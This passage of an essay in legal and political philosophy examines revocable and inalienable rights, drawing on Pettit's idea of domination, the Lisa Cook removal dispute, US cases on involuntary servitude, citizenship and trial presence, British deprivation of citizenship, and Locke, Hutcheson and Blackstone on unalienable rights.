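A right that another party can withdraw at will may still last for the holder's whole life. The political philosopher Philip Pettit thinks its holder can nevertheless be less free than someone whose right doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill.

Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, starts from Isaiah Berlin's picture of a free choice as a set of open doors. Berlin held that every door has to be open, not only the one the person wants to go through. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Pettit agrees, but imagines a doorkeeper who can shut any door whenever he likes. Even if the doorkeeper never shuts one, people go where they want only because he lets them. Pettit concludes that the doorkeeper controls their choice and that they are therefore not free in making it.

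He calls this kind of control *domination*. The classic example is a Roman slave with a kindly master, and a modern one is an employee whose employer can fire her at will. Even if the employer is generous and wishes they didn't have this power, she still depends on their goodwill.

Pettit thinks that workers whose employer could fire them for their politics are subject to someone else's will, even if the employer is certain never to do it. One might object that an unused power takes nothing away from anyone, since these workers can say what they like and seem much better off than workers who would lose their jobs for it. Pettit accepts that freedom from interference is also an ideal, and that it can help us choose between two systems that do equally well or badly on domination.

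Powers can also affect how people behave without anyone using them. According to the Supreme Court's official summary of *Cook*, which isn't part of the opinion, a weak standard of "cause" would have this effect. If any misstep could serve as a pretext for removing a governor, knowing this would weigh on him when he voted. A president could then influence interest rates without firing anybody. Pettit would go further and say that even a governor who felt no fear was dominated, but someone who rejects that claim still has a reason to worry about unused powers.

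Pettit's argument doesn't imply that every revocable right threatens freedom. Philosophers generally recognise that domination comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination notes. On Pettit's account, its degree depends partly on how difficult or dangerous it would be for someone to interfere. He also thinks that security in certain basic liberties, such as speech, religion and changing jobs, matters most. His test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A guest who can afford a hotel can probably do this with his host, but a worker may not be able to do it with the only employer in town.

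### Fixed conditions and independent review

If domination depends on how easily someone can interfere, an obvious remedy is to let the grantor withdraw the right only under fixed conditions and to have someone else check whether those conditions are met.

Fixed conditions for withdrawing a right give its holder little protection if the grantor makes the final decision on whether they are met. A host who promises to evict a guest only for bad behaviour, for example, can still evict him for anything if she alone decides what counts as bad. In *Cook*, the government argued that no court could review the president's finding of cause. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that letting the president remove Cook now would turn for-cause protection into "little more than at-will employment", as quoted in WTTW News' *Supreme Court Says Fed's Cook Can Keep Her Job for Now* (2026). He objected that the president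 could then act for any reason, without notice beforehand or review by a judge afterwards.

The condition also has to be narrow enough to give a reviewer something to check. The government argued in the alternative that "cause" covers any concern the president may have about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. The court found this too lenient, but found Cook's own definition too strict. Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought the statute requires only a cause. On his reading, a court could review every removal and would presumably uphold nearly all of them.

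The court held that before the president makes a final decision, a governor must receive an explanation of the evidence, a chance to respond and a deadline for doing so. This gives her a chance to correct a mistake before she loses the post. She isn't entitled to a trial, and an exchange of written documents may be enough. The ruling is interim. As the Congressional Research Service points out, no court has yet established the facts about Cook, and she may still lose.

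Together, these safeguards largely answer Pettit's worry about the president, because he can no longer remove a governor at will. Pettit thinks that even a convicted prisoner can count as a free person if he still lives under the same system of legal protection as everyone else. On this view, someone who loses a right under fair rules can have a freer status than someone who keeps all his comforts only as long as a master allows it.

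Whoever set the conditions for withdrawing a right may be able to change them. Congress could remove the for-cause protection of Federal Reserve governors. Members of the Federal Trade Commission could be removed only under fixed conditions and could challenge their removal in court, but a court took those conditions away. Adding another reviewer doesn't solve this problem, since someone may have power over that reviewer too.

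Pettit discusses a similar problem about the state, which must be strong enough to protect people from one another and is then probably strong enough to dominate them. He argues that the people who live under the laws should share equally in controlling them, and that basic liberties should be hard to repeal. People who dislike a decision should then be able to see it as "tough luck" and not as the work of someone hostile or indifferent to their interests. This requirement is much more demanding than independent review, and it is easier to apply to citizens than to guests, who don't usually get an equal vote on house rules.

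The conditions for withdrawing a right can also be unfair in themselves. Suppose a host puts it in writing that her guest must leave if he ever disagrees with her at dinner, and appoints an honest neighbour to judge whether he has. The guest knows what would get him evicted, and the neighbour's review stops her from evicting him on a whim. But he is still less free to speak, because she has attached a penalty to disagreeing, and Pettit counts penalties as interference. To be protected from the rule itself, he would need some say over the terms or somewhere else to stay. Pettit mentions comparable protections for spouses and workers, such as the right to divorce and the right to form a union.

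There can also be good reasons for letting someone withdraw a right at will. The majority in *Slaughter* thought that officials who exercise the president's executive power must answer to him, and that he must therefore be able to remove them. A commissioner's post also gives her power over the companies she regulates, and making it hard to remove her may leave them more dependent on her. A worker's protection against dismissal doesn't usually give her power over anyone. Pettit's argument is therefore stronger for rights that protect the holder than for posts that give the holder authority over others. He doesn't conclude that such officials should serve at will, though. He wants courts and bodies that set interest rates to be made up of people appointed under rules of transparency and accountability.

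### What a revocable claim is worth

A revocable claim can protect its holder against third parties as fully as an irrevocable one until it is revoked. If a neighbour drags a guest out of a spare room when the host hasn't asked the guest to leave, the neighbour violates the guest's right to be there, even though the host could have withdrawn it.

Revoking a right also doesn't normally cancel complaints about earlier violations of it. If an employer cheated a worker of her wages in March, she still has a complaint after being fired in April.

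The claim may, however, give very little protection against the person who can revoke it. If the host can end the guest's permission instantly, she never has to break her duty to him, because she can end the duty whenever it becomes inconvenient. The claim protects him more if she has to give notice. If she must give a month's notice, she owes him the room for that month whether she likes it or not, and he has time to find another one.

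Only an immunity can protect the guest beyond that, because it means the host has no power to end his right. Like a claim, it doesn't physically stop her from putting him out, but if she does, he still has the right and she still owes him the room. He can also make plans for next year or criticize her cooking without relying on her goodwill to keep his right.

Cook can have such an immunity against the president and still have none against Congress. A right is irrevocable, or "indefeasible" in older writing, only if nobody else can withdraw it. For a legal right, that would mean that neither the legislature nor anyone able to amend the constitution could withdraw it. Kurki's imaginary ban on torture, which forbids its own repeal, would meet this standard if such a clause could bind everyone.

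## Three legal examples: slavery, citizenship and presence at trial

An American can't sell herself into slavery, but a court can sentence her to forced labour for a crime. She can renounce her citizenship, but Congress can't take it away, even for serious misconduct. If she keeps shouting during her own trial, the judge can remove her from the courtroom until she is willing to behave. We can infer very little about how someone can lose one of these rights from how she can lose another.

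### Signing away freedom from slavery

The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, in force since 1865, abolished slavery and involuntary servitude, except as punishment for people convicted of crimes. It binds private employers as well as governments. But the word "involuntary" might suggest that the amendment allows servitude if the servant agreed to it beforehand.

In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a worker who left his job before his contract ended. In December 1907, Bailey signed a contract to work for the Riverside Company for a year at $12 a month. The company advanced him $15, which it was to recover by paying him only $10.75 a month. He worked through January and a few days of February, then left without repaying the money.

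Alabama punished workers who took an advance intending to defraud their employer. Under a 1903 amendment, a jury could infer this intent solely from a worker's failure, without just cause, to do the work or return the money. A state rule of evidence also stopped Bailey from testifying about his unstated intentions. The jury convicted him, and he had to pay a $30 fine and costs or do 136 days of hard labour.

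The court overturned the conviction. It noted that a worker could escape punishment by doing the work or refunding the money, and concluded that the law in effect made people work off their debts for fear of prison. It held that a worker who leaves a labour contract is liable for the loss he causes, "but not to enforced labor", so the company could sue Bailey for its $15 but nobody could force him to return to work.

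In Hohfeld's terms, Bailey had the power to take on a duty to work, and he broke that duty by leaving. But he had no power to give up his claim against being *forced* to work, so that claim is inalienable in Pino's strong sense.

Justice Holmes dissented. He thought that if breaking a labour contract is wrong, a state may add a criminal penalty to the damages to give people a further reason to keep their word. This is reasonable for contracts in general, but it would let a state pass laws under which a poor worker could leave his job only by going to prison, where he would also be forced to work.

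The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the question of consent in *United States v. Reynolds* (1914). Lawyers sometimes divided peonage, which is compulsory service to pay off a debt, into voluntary and involuntary kinds. The court said that these differ only in how they begin. Someone who agreed willingly is in the same position as someone who didn't, once neither can leave. The court didn't have to settle the philosophical arguments about slavery contracts, because it was interpreting an amendment that bans a condition, whatever led to it.

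### The exception for punishment

Freedom from servitude is much less secure against criminal courts. A state can sentence a convicted burglar to work and punish him if he refuses.

The burglar loses his freedom from servitude only when a court convicts and sentences him, not when he commits the burglary. If the householder catches him and makes him dig her garden for a month, she violates the Thirteenth Amendment. One could call his loss of the right forfeiture, but on the four questions that separate forfeiture from revocation, it is mostly withdrawal for cause, although the cause has to be a crime. A specificationist could say that he has lost nothing, because the right never covered convicted criminals. The amendment's wording fits that reading quite well, since the ban and its exception are in the same sentence.

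The exception doesn't cover all forced labor by convicts. In *Reynolds*, Alabama let a convicted man avoid serving his sentence if someone else paid his fine. In return, he agreed to work for that person for a fixed period, and he faced a separate punishment if he quit. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was peonage. The state could have sentenced him to work, but he couldn't bind himself to work for a private employer under threat of punishment. He had lost part of his freedom from servitude by committing a crime, but he still couldn't give up the rest by contract.

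In *Bailey*, the court closed another way around the ban by holding that a state can't use criminal law to create the servitude that the amendment forbids. If a state could make it a crime to refuse to work for a creditor, it could punish the refusal with forced labour and rely on the exception. With such a broad power to define crimes, it could revoke the right almost at will.

Many state constitutions contain a similar exception, and voters in at least eight states have removed it. ABA Journal's *Voters ban slavery as a form of punishment in 4 states* lists Colorado, Nebraska and Utah, which removed it before 2022, and Alabama, Oregon, Tennessee and Vermont, which did so that year. Nevada followed in 2024. The Ballot Initiative Strategy Center's *Voters End Slavery Loophole at the Ballot Box in 7 States* includes Nevada but leaves out Alabama, whose voters removed the exception as part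 of a general overhaul of the state constitution.

The new provisions differ. Alabama's constitution used to forbid involuntary servitude "otherwise than for the punishment of crime", and the change deleted those words and the rest of the clause, according to Human Trafficking Search. Tennessee kept a narrower exception that allows convicted inmates to work, Truthout reports. Oregon's amendment also lets courts and parole agencies order alternatives to prison as part of a sentence, according to Baptist News Global.

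Louisiana's voters rejected a change in 2022, but they may not have wanted to keep the exception. The ballot question asked whether to prohibit involuntary servitude "except as it applies to the otherwise lawful administration of criminal justice". Activists told Good Morning America that this wording confused people, since it sounds as if it would create an exception. California's voters rejected a more straightforward proposal in 2024.

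Removing the exception changes prisoners' rights only under state law. The Thirteenth Amendment allows forced labour as a punishment but doesn't require it, so a state can give its prisoners more protection. The Los Angeles Times (2022) reported that the 2022 votes didn't force any immediate change in prisons, but it predicted legal challenges to making prisoners work by threatening them with sanctions or the loss of privileges.

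Those challenges raise the difficult question of what counts as force. Suppose a prison cancels a man's phone calls because he won't work in the laundry. The prison could say it hasn't forced him, because phone calls were always a privilege it could withdraw. But *Reynolds* treats constant fear of punishment as enough to make work compulsory, and a man who can speak to his children only if he does the laundry may be under a good deal of pressure. If a prison controls everything that makes life bearable, it can threaten to withdraw privileges to compel much of the labour that the exception used to allow.

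### Giving up citizenship and having it taken away

American law treats citizenship in almost the opposite way. Citizens can give it up, but the government can't take it away as a penalty.

Albert Trop was an American soldier held in a military stockade in Morocco in 1944. He walked out, and the next day he willingly got into an Army truck that took him back to base. According to Today in Civil Liberties History, his desertion lasted only hours. A court martial convicted him and the Army dishonourably discharged him. When he applied for a passport in 1952, he learned that he had lost his citizenship under a 1940 law that took it from anyone dismissed for deserting in wartime.

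In *Trop v. Dulles* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down that provision, at least for a citizen by birth who hadn't given up his citizenship or become involved with another country. Chief Justice Warren wrote that citizenship is "not a license that expires upon misbehavior". He considered taking it away a cruel and unusual punishment, but only a plurality of the justices joined him, as Mahoney explains in *Trop v. Dulles 356 U.S. 86 (1958)*. Justice Brennan provided the fifth vote on the narrower ground that Congress has less power over citizenship when foreign affairs aren't involved. On the same day, he joined the majority in *Perez v. Brownell*, which allowed Congress to take citizenship from Americans who voted in foreign elections.

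After 1958, Congress could take away a person's citizenship for voting in a foreign election but not for desertion. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this inconsistency in *Afroyim v. Rusk* (1967). Afroyim was born in Poland, became an American citizen in 1926, moved to Israel in 1950 and voted there in 1951. In 1960 the State Department refused to renew his passport because of that vote. The court overruled *Perez* by five votes to four and held that Congress has no power to take citizenship from someone who hasn't voluntarily given it up.

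The majority relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, under which everyone born or naturalised in the United States and subject to its jurisdiction is a citizen. Its sponsors feared that a later Congress might take back the citizenship that Black Americans had just gained, so they protected it from ordinary legislation. This immunity is also stronger than a ban on cruel punishments, which a government could get around by saying that it was protecting its foreign policy rather than punishing anyone. The government had won *Perez* with roughly that argument.

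Justice Harlan's dissent identified a weakness in the majority's opinion. The court had said that a citizen must give up her citizenship "voluntarily", which can mean either that she intends to stop being a citizen or only that nobody forces her to do something that the law treats as giving up citizenship. Afroyim voted voluntarily in the second sense. If that were enough, Congress could list any acts it liked and say that everyone who committed them had voluntarily given up their citizenship. Congressman Lowndes of South Carolina had warned about this in 1818, when the House was debating a bill that only set out how people could renounce their citizenship. He feared that Congress would soon start presuming that people who did certain things meant to renounce it.

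In *Vance v. Terrazas* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court adopted the first meaning. Terrazas, who had both American and Mexican citizenship from birth, had signed an application for a certificate of Mexican nationality that renounced his allegiance to the United States. The court held that the government must prove that he intended to give up his American citizenship, but may presume that he signed voluntarily.

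Without that intent, a citizen hasn't relinquished anything, even if a statute says she has. She has forfeited her citizenship or had it withdrawn.

The government has to prove this intent only by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. Justices Marshall and Brennan objected in separate opinions in *Vance v. Terrazas*. Marshall accepted the rule about intent but wanted stronger proof, and Brennan thought a citizen by birth could lose her citizenship only by formally renouncing it. Their worry seems justified, because if a court can infer intent from fairly weak evidence, some people who never meant to give up their citizenship will lose it. It is also odd that a citizen accused of no wrongdoing has less protection than a naturalised citizen accused of fraud, since the government must meet a much higher standard of proof to cancel a naturalisation.

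Someone who renounces American citizenship can't get it back by changing her mind. She has to apply for it like any other foreigner. American law lets her renounce it even if that leaves her without a country. The Board of Immigration Appeals (1978) held that a man who had renounced all allegiance to the United States to become a "world citizen" was no longer an American, even though no other country had accepted him. Becoming stateless can be a disaster, but it doesn't take away a person's standing. The United States still owes a stateless person within its borders a fair trial and protection from assault.

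### Citizenship obtained by fraud

*Afroyim* doesn't protect people who weren't entitled to citizenship. The court observed in a footnote that a naturalisation obtained unlawfully can be set aside. Suppose a man hides a murder conviction when he applies for citizenship, and a court later cancels his naturalisation. This is annulment in the strict sense, because American law treats the cancellation as taking effect on the day he was naturalised, so he was never validly a citizen.

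The distinction is easy to abuse, though. Under American immigration law, if a naturalised citizen joins an organisation within five years of naturalisation, and membership would have barred her from becoming a citizen, a court may infer that she was not loyal to the Constitution when she applied. Formally, she loses her citizenship because of what was true when she received it, but in practice because of what she did later. Alabama used a similar presumption against Bailey when it treated his leaving the job as evidence that he had intended fraud when he took it.

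British law less often treats citizenship obtained by fraud as void. Someone who became a British citizen by lying about his past normally remains a citizen until the home secretary makes an order depriving him of citizenship. Losing citizenship this way is closer to withdrawal for cause, even though the fraud happened before he became a citizen.

### The British power to deprive

Unlike Congress, the home secretary may also deprive someone of citizenship. Under the British Nationality Act 1981, she may do so if she is satisfied that it is "conducive to the public good". The main limit is that she may not make the person stateless. Since 2014 there has been an exception for naturalised citizens whose conduct has seriously damaged the country's vital interests, if she has reasonable grounds to believe that they can acquire another nationality.

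The Shamima Begum case shows how this power differs from forfeiture. Begum grew up in London and travelled to Syria in 2015, aged fifteen, to join the Islamic State group. The home secretary deprived her of citizenship in 2019 on national security grounds. The government argued that this didn't make her stateless because she had Bangladeshi citizenship through her parents, although Bangladesh has said it won't admit her. In 2023 the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, the tribunal that hears such appeals, found a credible suspicion that she had been trafficked to Syria for sexual exploitation, but upheld the order. The Court of Appeal agreed in 2024, and the UK Supreme Court refused a further appeal. She then took her case to the European Court of Human Rights, which in December 2025 published questions for the British government about trafficking.

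Critics find it unjust that a girl who may have been a trafficking victim should lose her citizenship. Her age and the suspected trafficking bear on whether she was to blame, so they would be central if citizenship were a right that people forfeit by doing wrong. But the legal test is whether depriving her of citizenship serves the public good, and a person can be dangerous without being at fault. The home secretary's cause for revoking citizenship is therefore partly a prediction. This makes it harder for citizens to know in advance what would put their citizenship at risk, and harder for a tribunal to find that the home secretary was wrong.

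The power also doesn't apply equally to all citizens. A woman who has been British since birth and has no other nationality is immune to it, but her neighbour with an Italian father may not be, even if they commit the same crime together. A rule against statelessness is humane, but it makes the security of a person's citizenship depend on another country's nationality law.

In February 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that if an order depriving someone of citizenship fails on appeal, the person was a citizen all along. But under an act Parliament passed that October, someone who wins an appeal doesn't get her citizenship back until the government has used up its own appeals or the time for them has passed. Lisa Cook, by contrast, kept her post at the Federal Reserve while the courts considered her removal. Who has the right in the meantime matters a great deal if a case takes five years, even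 though neither rule settles who should win.

British citizens can also renounce their citizenship, but they can't make themselves stateless by doing so. If someone renounces and doesn't have another nationality within six months, the law treats her as having been British throughout. In rare cases, though, the home secretary may take away a person's citizenship at the risk of leaving her stateless. The United States, by contrast, lets its citizens make themselves stateless but won't make them stateless as a punishment.

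### Losing and regaining a place at one's trial

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives a criminal defendant the right to confront the witnesses against him, which includes the right to be in the courtroom during his trial. In *Illinois v. Allen* (1970), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a defendant who wanted to attend his trial but made it impossible to hold the trial while he was in the room.

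Allen was on trial in 1957 for robbing a bartender of $200 at gunpoint. He insisted on representing himself and questioned the first potential juror at such length that the judge stopped him. Allen argued, said that the judge would be "a corpse" after lunch, and threw his appointed lawyer's papers on the floor. The judge warned that he would remove Allen after one more outburst, and then did so. After lunch the judge let him return on condition that he behaved. Allen said he would keep talking throughout the trial, and the judge sent him out again. He missed most of the prosecution's case but came back for his own defence after giving some assurances about his conduct.

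A federal appeals court thought the right to be present was absolute, and that the judge should have kept Allen in the courtroom, tied up and gagged if he wouldn't keep quiet. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that a defendant can lose the right if he has been warned and is still so disruptive that the trial can't go on with him there. He can reclaim it as soon as he is willing to behave. The Supreme Court mentioned gagging and contempt of court as other options, but regarded gagging as a last resort, partly because a gagged defendant can hardly talk to his lawyer.

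Allen's loss is best described as a suspension. He had no claim to be in the room while he was disrupting the trial, but he could always regain it. A prison sentence, by contrast, usually continues even if the prisoner is sorry on the first day. The judge removed Allen to continue the trial, not to punish him, so there was no reason to keep him out once he was willing to be quiet. The suspension also resembles a weak waiver, because the holder can decide to take the right back, although he has to change his behaviour to do so.

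The suspension still had permanent effects, since Allen could return for the defence case but couldn't make the court select the jury again. Justice Brennan, who agreed with the result, thought a court should therefore make reasonable efforts to keep an absent defendant informed and in touch with his lawyer. That seems right, since a judge who only needs quiet in the courtroom has no reason to deprive the defendant of more than his presence there.

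Restoring a right on condition of good behaviour is fair only if the holder can behave. Justice Douglas doubted that Allen could. A hearing in 1956 had found him unfit to stand trial, although a later one found him fit. If Allen couldn't control his outbursts, neither the warning nor the promise of readmission gave him a real chance to keep his right. The judge might still have had to remove him so that the trial could continue, but Allen would not have been solely to blame for losing the right.

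Douglas also worried about who decides that a defendant is being disruptive. In 1670 a London court tried the Quaker William Penn for causing a riot after he preached in the street. When Penn kept asking which law he had broken, the court called him a "pestilent fellow" and sent him to a small room in the corner. A judge may find it hard to tell a defendant who is sabotaging the trial from one who is asking an awkward question. Under *Allen*, a judge can remove a defendant only if he makes it impossible to carry on the trial, but the judge who decides this is often the person the defendant has insulted.

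### Waiver, forfeiture and waiver by conduct

In *Allen*, the majority wrote that Allen "lost" his right, while Brennan wrote that he had "surrendered" it. Brennan's word seems wrong, because Allen kept demanding to stay. American courts have since tried to choose their terms more carefully, but those terms don't match the philosophers' very well.

*United States v. Olano* (1993) concerned two directors of a savings and loan association who were tried for taking part in a kickback scheme. The judge let two alternate jurors sit in on the jury's deliberations, contrary to a federal rule, and neither defendant objected. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished waiver, which is intentionally giving up a known right, from forfeiture, which it defined as failing to assert a right in time. A defendant can forfeit an objection in this sense without any wrongdoing, for example because their lawyer was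 looking for a document when the objection should have been made.

If the defendants had waived the rule, there would have been no error to correct on appeal. Because they had only forfeited their objection, an appeals court could still correct the error, but only if it was obvious and affected their substantial rights. This normally required the defendants to show that the error had influenced the outcome. If they had objected at the time, the government would have had to show that it hadn't. They couldn't show that the alternates had made any difference, so they lost.

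In Pino's terms, *Olano* forfeiture damages the protective perimeter of a right more than its core. The judge still broke the rule, but the defendants had lost the easier way to get a remedy. Courts can be reluctant to treat careless words as a waiver. In one later case, a judge misstated a man's criminal history at sentencing and his lawyer said "no objection". The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this was forfeiture and that it could still review the mistake.

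The Third Circuit had earlier discussed how a defendant can lose a right through misconduct, in *United States of America v. Ronald J. Goldberg* (1995). Goldberg was a prisoner accused of forging a magistrate's signature to get unlimited access to the prison law library. He fell out with his appointed lawyer, who told the trial judge by telephone that Goldberg had threatened to kill him. The judge let the lawyer withdraw without hearing from Goldberg, then told Goldberg to hire another within a week or represent himself. Goldberg asked for more time to raise the money. The judge refused and ruled that Goldberg had waived his right to a lawyer by his conduct, although Goldberg had said repeatedly that he was not waiving it. Goldberg defended himself, and the jury convicted him.

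The appeals court ordered a new trial. It explained that a defendant who waives a lawyer must do so knowingly and voluntarily, after the judge has told him about the dangers of representing himself. A defendant who forfeits the right loses it regardless of what he knew or intended, so forfeiture seems to require extremely serious misconduct. "Waiver by conduct" falls between these. If a judge has warned a defendant that he will lose his lawyer if he keeps delaying the trial, the judge may treat further misconduct as a request to represent himself. The misconduct can be less serious than for forfeiture, but the defendant must also have been told about the dangers of representing himself. Nobody had explained these to Goldberg, so he hadn't waived his right by conduct. The finding that he had threatened his lawyer couldn't support forfeiture either, because he had taken no part in the process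 that led to it.

| | Must the defendant intend to give up the right? | Must he know that he will lose it? | Does it take misconduct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiver | Yes | Yes | No |
| Forfeiture in *Olano* | No | No | No, missing the moment to object is enough |
| Forfeiture in *Goldberg* | No | No | Yes, and it must be extremely serious |
| Waiver by conduct | No | Yes, from a warning | Yes, but it can be less serious |

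"Waiver by conduct" is a misleading name. A defendant who shouts that he wants a lawyer isn't asking to do without one, even if he keeps misbehaving after a warning. The Third Circuit noticed this and suggested that "forfeiture with knowledge" might be a better term, but kept using the old one. The old name makes the loss sound like the defendant's choice, which makes it easier to accept that he can lose his lawyer for fairly minor misconduct.

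A warning makes the loss of a right fairer because it gives the defendant a chance to avoid it. But a warning alone can't justify the loss, just as a thief's knowledge of the penalty can't alone justify the punishment. The judge also needs a reason why the misconduct is incompatible with the right. In *Allen* that reason was obvious, because the court couldn't have held a trial while Allen was shouting. The reason is weaker when a defendant is only slow to hire a lawyer.

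American courts don't apply the logic of waiver by conduct to citizenship. The 1940 law stated that Americans who voted in a foreign election would lose their citizenship, and Afroyim voted in Israel anyway. By that logic, he had chosen to give up his citizenship. The court refused to infer that from his vote, and since *Terrazas* the government has had to prove that a citizen intended to give up citizenship. One explanation for the difference is that a disruptive defendant can prevent a trial from proceeding, whereas a citizen who votes in a foreign election doesn't prevent the government from functioning.

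### The three rights compared

| Right | Can the holder give it up? | Does wrongdoing end it without anyone's decision? | Can another party withdraw it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freedom from involuntary servitude, under the US Constitution | No | No | Yes, a court can as a punishment for crime |
| The same freedom, under Vermont's constitution | No | No | No |
| American citizenship | Yes, if she intends to | No | No, although a court can annul a naturalisation obtained by fraud |
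| British citizenship | Yes, if she has or soon acquires another nationality | No | Yes, the home secretary can for the public good, within limits on statelessness |
| Presence at one's own trial, in the United States | Yes, for instance by staying away once it has begun | No | Yes, the judge can after a warning, until the defendant is willing to behave |

A wrongdoer loses any of these rights only after a court, a judge or a minister makes a decision, and they could usually have decided otherwise. The judge in Allen's trial could have held him in contempt instead of removing him from the courtroom, and a court that may sentence a burglar to forced labour may instead send him to prison without it.

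The "No" entries in the last column apply only to ordinary lawmakers and officials. Americans could amend the Constitution to let Congress take citizenship away, and Vermont's voters could restore the exception they removed in 2022.

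## What the natural-rights doctrine of inalienability rules out

Americans can renounce their citizenship, but Congress can't take it away. Many people think the "unalienable" rights in the Declaration of Independence are similar, in that no government may take them but their holders may give them up or forfeit them. If they are right, the natural-rights doctrine of inalienability rules out only having a right withdrawn by someone else.

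The writers who developed the doctrine support only part of this thesis. They held that people can't give certain rights away, which contradicts the thesis. Locke and Blackstone said explicitly that people can forfeit the right to life, which is consistent with it. Both men also held that a ruler may not take people's rights whenever he likes, but that conclusion needs a further argument about where rulers get their power.

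### What the early writers held

Locke argued in the chapter on slavery in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a man can't agree to become a slave. A master may kill his slave whenever he pleases, but a man has no such power over his own life, and nobody can give more power than he has himself.

Locke knew that people in the Bible sold themselves, but he called this "drudgery", not slavery. The master couldn't kill such a servant, had to release him after a fixed time, and had to free him at once if he lost an eye or a tooth. So Locke thought people could sell their labour on harsh terms, as long as they didn't put themselves under someone's absolute and arbitrary power.

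The Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson proposed a more general test in his *Inquiry into the Original of our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725). A right is alienable only if people can in fact transfer it and if transferring it could serve a valuable purpose. The right to judge for oneself what is true fails the first condition. A woman may promise to believe whatever her bishop tells her, but she can't make herself believe it. The right to worship God as one thinks best fails the second, because Hutcheson saw no value in making people worship in a way they believe displeases God.

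Hutcheson also denied that we can give anyone a direct right over our lives that would let him kill us at will. But he thought our right over our lives is alienable to the extent that we may risk them for the public good and let others direct the risk, as soldiers do when they obey a general.

In *Inalienable Rights*, Ellerman traces the doctrine from the Reformation idea of liberty of conscience through Hutcheson to the Declaration. His own argument that nobody can transfer their agency resembles Hutcheson's first condition, applied to decisions instead of beliefs.

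Claremont Review of Books' *Our rights are either alienable or unalienable* presents Hutcheson as challenging Locke, who had called life, liberty and estate all "property". The contrast seems exaggerated, since Locke, despite using that word, denied that a man can sell himself. But the article usefully points out that a person can sell anything she owns and still have an inalienable right to acquire more, like Feinberg's man who gives everything away.

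Blackstone, like Locke, held that natural rights limit legislatures as well as individuals. In *Commentaries on the Law of England* (1765), he wrote that no human legislature has the power to abridge or destroy natural rights such as life and liberty, unless the owner commits an act that amounts to a forfeiture. According to the National Constitution Center, Blackstone was cited as an authority more often than Locke between 1760 and 1800, especially after 1776, when the American states were writing constitutions.

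Blackstone's chapter on individual rights, reprinted as *Blackstone on the Absolute Rights of Individuals*, describes life as a gift from God that neither the person himself nor anyone else may dispose of merely on their own authority. But English law had once let people give up most of their legal rights. A man who became a monk counted as dead in law, so his heir took his estate and any lease granted for his lifetime ended. He presumably kept his right to life, so killing him would still have been murder.

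In *The Rights of the Colonists* (1772), Samuel Adams, a leader of colonial resistance in Boston, called it absurd to suppose that people could renounce their essential natural rights on entering society, since governments exist to protect those rights. If people did renounce them through fear, fraud or mistake, he wrote, the "eternal law of reason" and the purpose of society would make the renunciation void (text in *Amendment IX*, a selection of documents on the US Constitution). Adams added that freedom is a gift from God, which people have no power to give away.

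The Virginia Declaration of Rights of June 1776 contains an unusual version of the doctrine. Under its first article, people entering society cannot deprive their *descendants* of certain inherent rights by any agreement, so the article limits what one person can do to another's rights. *Hutcheson on Liberty and Happiness* (Leidhold, 2004) quotes the third article, under which government ought to exist for the common benefit, protection and security of the people. The Declaration of Independence followed a month later with its claim that the Creator has endowed all men with unalienable rights, but it does not define "unalienable".

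### Three readings of "unalienable"

The philosopher B. A. Richards argued in 1969 that later critics had misunderstood the word "inalienable", and Feinberg follows him. Both take an inalienable right to be one that the holder can't give away even if she wants to. Natural-rights writers tended to call a right "indefeasible" if others can't take it without the holder's consent. Feinberg reports that most of them denied that natural rights are indefeasible.

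In popular use, an "inalienable" right is one that a government can't take away. A further reading connects this to the idea that people can't surrender their rights to a ruler. If they can't, then a ruler whose authority comes from the people never received the power to withdraw those rights.

| Reading | Can the holder give the right up? | Can a ruler withdraw it at will? | Can the holder forfeit it? |
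| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Richards and Feinberg | No | The word doesn't settle this | Yes |
| Popular | The word doesn't settle this | No | The word doesn't settle this |
| Lack of power | No | No | Yes |

As Feinberg describes it, Thomas Hobbes's view was that people have a natural liberty to defend their own lives, which nobody in his right mind would bargain away to form a government. People can't surrender this right, but it doesn't protect them from their ruler. Even a prisoner condemned to death has no duty to cooperate with his executioner, but the executioner has no duty to spare him either. Feinberg mentions a novel by Stephen Becker in which a wrongly convicted man kills his hangman, and the judge follows Hobbes and acquits him. On Hobbes's view, the hangman wouldn't have infringed any right of the prisoner's if he had killed him first.

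Richards and Feinberg's reading is coherent and fits Samuel Adams well. Their appeal to the dictionary is less convincing. Feinberg says critics could have avoided the confusion by consulting a good dictionary, but the Webster's entry he quotes gives "indefeasible" as the first meaning of "inalienable" and "incapable of being surrendered" as the second.

The best evidence for the popular reading is the purpose of the Declaration of Independence. Its signers were accusing George III of abusing his power, so they had no obvious reason to call rights "unalienable" if the word meant only that people can't give them away.

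But kings often defended their power by claiming that their subjects, or their subjects' ancestors, had agreed to it. Someone who thinks that people can't surrender their liberty can reply that any such agreement was void. Adams had this situation in mind when he discussed what people could renounce on entering society. The Declaration's purpose therefore fits the lack-of-power reading at least as well as the popular one.

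### Nobody can give more power than he has

In the chapter on legislatures in Locke's *Second Treatise*, he extends his argument about slavery to governments. It has roughly these steps:

1. In a state of nature, where there is no government, nobody has an absolute, arbitrary power over his own life, or over anyone else's life, liberty or possessions.
2. Nobody can transfer more power than he has.
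3. A legislature has only the power that the members of society transferred to it.
4. So a legislature has no absolute, arbitrary power over anyone's life, liberty or possessions.
5. A power to withdraw people's rights to these things at will would be an absolute, arbitrary power.
6. So a legislature can't withdraw these rights at will.

Locke states the first four steps almost in these words, and concludes that a legislature can never have a right to destroy, enslave or deliberately impoverish its subjects. He leaves the fifth step implicit, but comes close to it when he says that a person has no property in something another can by right take whenever he pleases. This overstates the point, because a revocable right can still protect its holder against third parties, but Locke was worried about the person who can revoke it.

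A football referee might seem to be an obvious counterexample to the second premise. No player has the power to send another off the pitch, but the players can agree to have a referee who does. Locke could answer that each player has the power to bind himself to leave when the referee tells him to, so the referee's power over all twenty-two players is just the sum of what each of them could give.

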